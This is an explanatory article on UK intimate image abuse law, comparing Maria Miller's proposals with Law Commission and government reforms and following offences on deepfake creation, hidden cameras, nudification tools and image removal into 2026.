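| | Law Commission | Miller's clauses | Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing without consent, whatever the motive | Up to six months | Up to six months | Up to six months |
| Sharing to cause distress or for sexual gratification | Up to two or three years | Up to three years | Up to two years |
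| Threatening to share | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing altered images and deepfakes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymity and special measures for victims | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex offenders' register for some who share for sexual gratification | Yes | No | Yes |
| Repeal of section 33 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Taking images, or installing equipment to take them | Yes | No | No |

In some respects the government went further than Miller's draft. Her clauses would have put the offences in the Online Safety Act and left section 33 in force. The government repealed section 33 and put the offences in the Sexual Offences Act 2003, where she had wanted such an offence since 2014. It fell short of her draft mainly by setting a lower maximum sentence for the more serious offences, though two years was within the range the Commission had suggested.

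When the bill completed its passage, Maria Miller said she was especially proud that "my intimate image abuse amendments will become law". Parliament had passed the government's amendments rather than hers, but they contained the same four offences she had proposed. The Commission's offences of taking an image and installing equipment were not yet in any bill.

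## Where did Miller think the reforms fell short, and were the gaps closed?

Miller wanted to outlaw making fake intimate images, but the Law Commission did not. She complained that the government adopted the Commission's other proposals slowly and in pieces. She also wanted several things that the Commission's offences did not cover, such as money for victims' services. Parliament has since created most of the crimes she asked for, but largely after she lost her seat in 2024.

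| What Miller wanted | Why the 2023 reforms lacked it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An offence of making fake intimate images | The Commission advised against it | In force since 6 February |
| Offences of taking images and installing equipment | Outside the scope of the Online Safety Bill | Passed in April, but not in force by late July |
| A ban on nudification tools | Not among the Commission's offences | In force since 29 June |
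| Faster removal of images | Not among the Commission's offences | New duties and court orders in the 2026 Act |
| Compulsory labels on AI images | Not among the Commission's offences | Not part of the new offences |
| Ofcom fines to fund victims' services | Ministers preferred ordinary grants | Not adopted |
| A standing committee to review the Act | Ministers pointed to reviews already in the bill | Not adopted |

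### Making a fake image

Miller raised deepfakes in Parliament on 2 July 2018, when MPs were considering the upskirting bill. According to Hansard, she warned that "we shall be back here again shortly" to discuss abuses the law did not cover. People were making deepfakes of well-known actors, and she asked what would stop them doing the same to an ex or to a stranger they had photographed in the street. She also thought it inconsistent that flashing could be a sex offence when the law treated deepfake pornography as "simple harassment".

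Maria Miller was not yet clearly asking for a ban on making an intimate image without sharing it. Her example was someone who posted the picture on a website, and the model she recommended, a 2017 law in New South Wales, covered taking and distributing images. Her committee went further that October and recommended a ban on non-consensual "creation". By 2021 she wanted it to be a sex crime to "use nudification software to create nude images", which would apply even to someone who never showed the images to anyone.

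On 5 December 2022 Maria Miller told the Commons that the taking and making of sexual images without consent "formed part of the Law Commission's recommendations". The Commission had recommended an offence of taking such images, as she said, but had advised against an offence of making altered ones, mainly because it thought most of the harm came from sharing them. Miller praised the Commission's team for "an amazing job of work" but did not mention that they disagreed with her about making altered images. She published the speech on her website with the same wording.

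The Commission's recommendations did not include an offence of making a deepfake, so ministers could carry out all of them and still leave it lawful to make one. On 12 September 2023 Miller told the justice minister Edward Argar that there were "still gaps in the law when it comes to the making of those images", and asked when he would legislate. According to Parallel Parliament, Argar replied that the government would implement "the full package of measures in the Law Commission report" as soon as it had parliamentary time. He had therefore not promised to close the gap she had asked about.

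Miller had made a fuller case in *AI Regulation* earlier in 2023, when the government consulted on its plans for regulating AI. She explained that in 2019 a realistic fake required hundreds of photographs or video recordings, so only famous women were practical targets, but four years later one photograph from a social media account was enough. She expected women outside the public eye to become the majority of victims, and wanted making and taking intimate images without consent to become crimes "without delay". She added that Parliament had missed its chance to protect women "at the dawn of the internet" but could still do so in the early days of AI.

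### The dispute over intent

The government changed its position in April 2024, when it promised an offence of creating sexually explicit deepfakes, punishable by an unlimited fine. It put the offence into the Criminal Justice Bill as new clause 86, which MPs debated on 15 May.

Miller was pleased that ministers had acted but thought they had drafted the clause badly. It applied only if the creator acted for sexual gratification or intended to cause humiliation, alarm or distress. She had spent years arguing against such motive requirements, and the Online Safety Act's base offence had none. "I thought that we had dealt with that argument, but clearly we have not," she said, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Maria Miller contributions to the Criminal Justice Bill 2023-24*.

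Miller told MPs that many people made such images for money, for fun, for their friends or to add to a collection. At one point she said the clause required an intention to cause alarm, distress or humiliation. It also covered sexual gratification, which she mentioned later in the speech. Her example of collectors was rather weak, because many presumably want the pictures for sexual gratification. People who made the images for fun were a better example. A man who nudified a colleague's holiday photograph out of curiosity could have denied both motives, and the prosecution would have had to disprove his denial.

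Laura Farris, the minister, replied that the clause did require lack of consent. This was true, but it did not answer the complaint that the clause also required a motive. Farris called the offence a "novel new measure" and asked Miller to accept a gradual approach. She also reminded Miller that the Commission had recommended no legislation on creating these images, and said the government had "diverged from its point of view" because it saw their creation as a gateway to more serious offending.

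Farris was worried about criminalising teenage boys, so just creating an image would not carry a prison sentence or put anyone on the sex offenders' register. These limits made the motive requirement harder to justify, since they already protected immature offenders from the heaviest consequences.

Miller suggested that ministers either extend the Online Safety Act's base offence to cover producing an image or rewrite their own clause so that it depended on consent. She said the chair of the Justice Committee agreed with her, and at the end of the debate Farris assured Miller that she would consider the change. MPs added the clause to the bill unamended, as UK Parliament's *Criminal Justice Bill (Report Stage Decisions)* (2024) confirms. A week later Rishi Sunak called a general election, and the bill fell.

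### How making became a crime

Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, took up the cause in the House of Lords. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Bill to outlaw deepfakes to be debated in Parliament* (2024), her private member's bill would have made it an offence to take or create a sexually explicit image of someone without consent, or to solicit someone else to do so. McGlynn (2025), in *Parliament Debates Proposed Deepfake Law*, described working closely with Owen on the bill, which was based on consent regardless of motive. Peers from all parties supported it on 13 December 2024, but the new Labour government did not.

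Labour had promised its own law in its manifesto. Sackman (2025), in *Government Amendment at Report Stage*, told the Women and Equalities Committee on 22 January that ministers would put a creation offence into the Data (Use and Access) Bill rather than wait for their planned crime bill. The draft offence included the same two motives that Miller had objected to eight months earlier.

Ministers then gave way, and Durham University's *Changing the law on explicit deepfakes* (2025) reported in February that the government would adopt a consent-based proposal drafted by McGlynn and Owen. Section 138 of the resulting Act makes it an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. It also criminalises requesting one. In January Sackman had planned to use the existing law on encouraging crime for requests, so on this point too the final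 Act was closer to Owen's bill.

Under this law, a man who makes a fake nude image from a colleague's photograph and keeps it on his phone commits an offence, whatever his reason. A court can take away the image and the phone. Prosecutors must bring the case within six months of having enough evidence and within three years of the offence. The longer limit matters because a victim may not discover a fake that was kept private for some time.

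The Act received Royal Assent in June 2025, but the offence did not take effect until the following year. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, explained that bringing it into force by regulations gave the government time to manage its impacts. The government came under pressure to hurry in January 2026, when X users were making and sharing sexualised pictures of real women and children with the platform's AI tool, Grok.

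On 12 January the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that the creation offence would come into force that week, according to Westminster Brief's *Social Media* (2026). Ministers signed the regulations that week, but *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) set the date at 6 February. Two days after Kendall's statement, Owen told the Lords that she and survivors had been asking ministers since June to start enforcing the law. Her frustration, also recorded in *Social Media*, was reasonable, because ministers took only days to sign the regulations once they were embarrassed over Grok.

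Miller does not appear to have commented publicly on this law. It includes both things she asked for in May 2024, an offence of making intimate images and a test based on consent.

### Taking images and hidden cameras

The Online Safety Act gave victims of image sharing the anonymity that Miller had demanded, but it did not cover taking an intimate image or installing a hidden camera, and those offences took much longer. The government put both into the Criminal Justice Bill in November 2023, and James Cleverly, the home secretary, said the law now had a "comprehensive and coherent package" on intimate image abuse. Miller welcomed the provisions warmly. In a committee debate in January 2024, the minister credited her with identifying the problem of proving intent, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13*. These offences were also lost when the bill fell at the election.

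Labour revived them, promising on 7 January 2025 to include them in a Crime and Policing Bill (Hansard, *Intimate Image Abuse and Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, 2025). It published the bill the next month, and the bill became law on 29 April 2026, nearly four years after the Commission's report.

Schedule 13 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) closely follows the Commission's scheme for taking and installing, with a maximum of two years in prison for the more serious offences. It also creates an offence, not among the Commission's five, of copying an intimate picture that someone has shared only for a limited time, for example by taking a screenshot.

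None of this was in force by late July 2026. Until ministers bring these offences into force, the police have to use the older offences of voyeurism and upskirting, which still require proof of a motive. As a result, a man who secretly photographs a colleague undressing for a laugh may not be committing a crime, although making a fake nude of her for the same reason is now an offence.

### Nudification tools

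In a debate for International Women's Day in 2021, Miller first called for companies to withdraw nudification apps. In May 2024 she feared that new clause 86 would let the apps' owners avoid liability by saying that they only wanted to make money. She asked Farris how the government would make the apps unlawful "once and for all". The clause was poorly suited to banning the apps in any case, because it dealt with people who created images, and a company that supplies software may not create any itself.

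Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing, including a program or online service, for use as a generator of purported intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person would think it was for that use, so a company cannot avoid liability by saying it acted for profit. The maximum sentence is three years, and managers who consent to the offence are liable along with the company.

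General-purpose AI tools are harder to judge, because people can misuse them in ways the supplier didn't intend. The Act gives suppliers a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from creating images without consent. How much the law affects large AI companies will probably depend on what counts as reasonable.

Kendall promised this offence in her statement on Grok, but it also came from the government's strategy on violence against women and girls and an amendment by Baroness Bertin, according to Hanson and Levitt's *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026). The offence came into force on 29 June 2026, and the Home Office gave the police guidance in October in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

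### Removing and labelling images

A conviction does not remove a picture from the internet. In her response on AI, Miller gave the example of Abdul Elahi, who received a 32-year sentence in 2021 for sexually blackmailing hundreds of victims. The Revenge Porn Helpline had reported 150,000 pieces of content from the case, and 15,000 remained online because British internet providers considered them lawful and would not block them. Miller wrote that victims wanted removal more than anything else.

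Miller wanted to outlaw making and taking intimate images, so that providers would treat them more like images of child abuse. She repeated the argument in May 2024, when Caroline Nokes, by then chair of the Women and Equalities Committee, complained that sharing was a crime but the content itself was not illegal. A making offence could help, but it punishes the maker and does not by itself require anyone to delete copies.

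Later measures were more direct. The Labour government added the sharing offences to the Online Safety Act's priority list, as Nokes had wanted, and in January 2026 Kendall said she would add the creation offence too. Owen was meanwhile asking for a 48-hour limit on taking images down and a registry of digital fingerprints to help sites recognise known images. Ministers had refused both in December, but the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* included a 48-hour takedown duty. According to the *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, courts will also be able to order the deletion of images after a conviction, and must give reasons if they do not.

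Miller also wanted a compulsory digital watermark on every image that AI had generated or altered. She acknowledged that a label would show that a picture was fake but would not undo the harm to the woman in it, and that people with bad intentions would be unlikely to add one. The new offences do not require labels. A general AI law might, but in January 2026 the opposition in the Lords was still complaining that the government had given no clear timetable for such a law.

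### Victims' services and a standing committee

Miller's new clause 23, which was unrelated to the Commission's work, would have required the government to spend a proportion of Ofcom's fines under the Online Safety Bill on services for victims. She argued in December 2022 that the bill would recognise thousands more offences, and that their victims would need support. She expected the Treasury to find the idea unusual, but said it had just done something similar with fines on water companies.

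Paul Scully, the digital minister, sympathised with the aim but did not accept the clause. According to Parallel Parliament, he said that funding for victim and witness services would rise to £192 million a year by 2024–25, and that the government wanted support to be consistent. His concern about consistency was reasonable, because income from fines is unpredictable and a helpline has to pay its staff every month. But the £192 million covered victims of all crimes, and Miller was concerned about specialist services. She repeated the proposal in 2023, noting that the Revenge Porn Helpline had only a small team.

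She also wanted a standing committee, possibly of both Houses, to keep the Act under review. She thought the law was too complicated to leave unreviewed, and did not want Parliament to spend "another five or 10 years" catching up. Scully replied that the bill already contained review points.

Julian Knight, who chaired the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, objected more strongly. He said party whips would appoint the members of any committee created by a bill, and that later governments would copy the idea until such committees displaced the existing select committees. He preferred a temporary committee to examine the Act after a year, and suggested that his own sub-committee on disinformation could also look at it.

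Knight objected to how Parliament would choose the members, and Miller could have met that objection by proposing that MPs elect them. Existing committees have since done some of the work she had in mind. Nokes's 2024 amendment came from evidence victims had given her committee, and in January 2026 Chi Onwurah, another committee chair, pressed Kendall to close the Act's gaps on generative AI.
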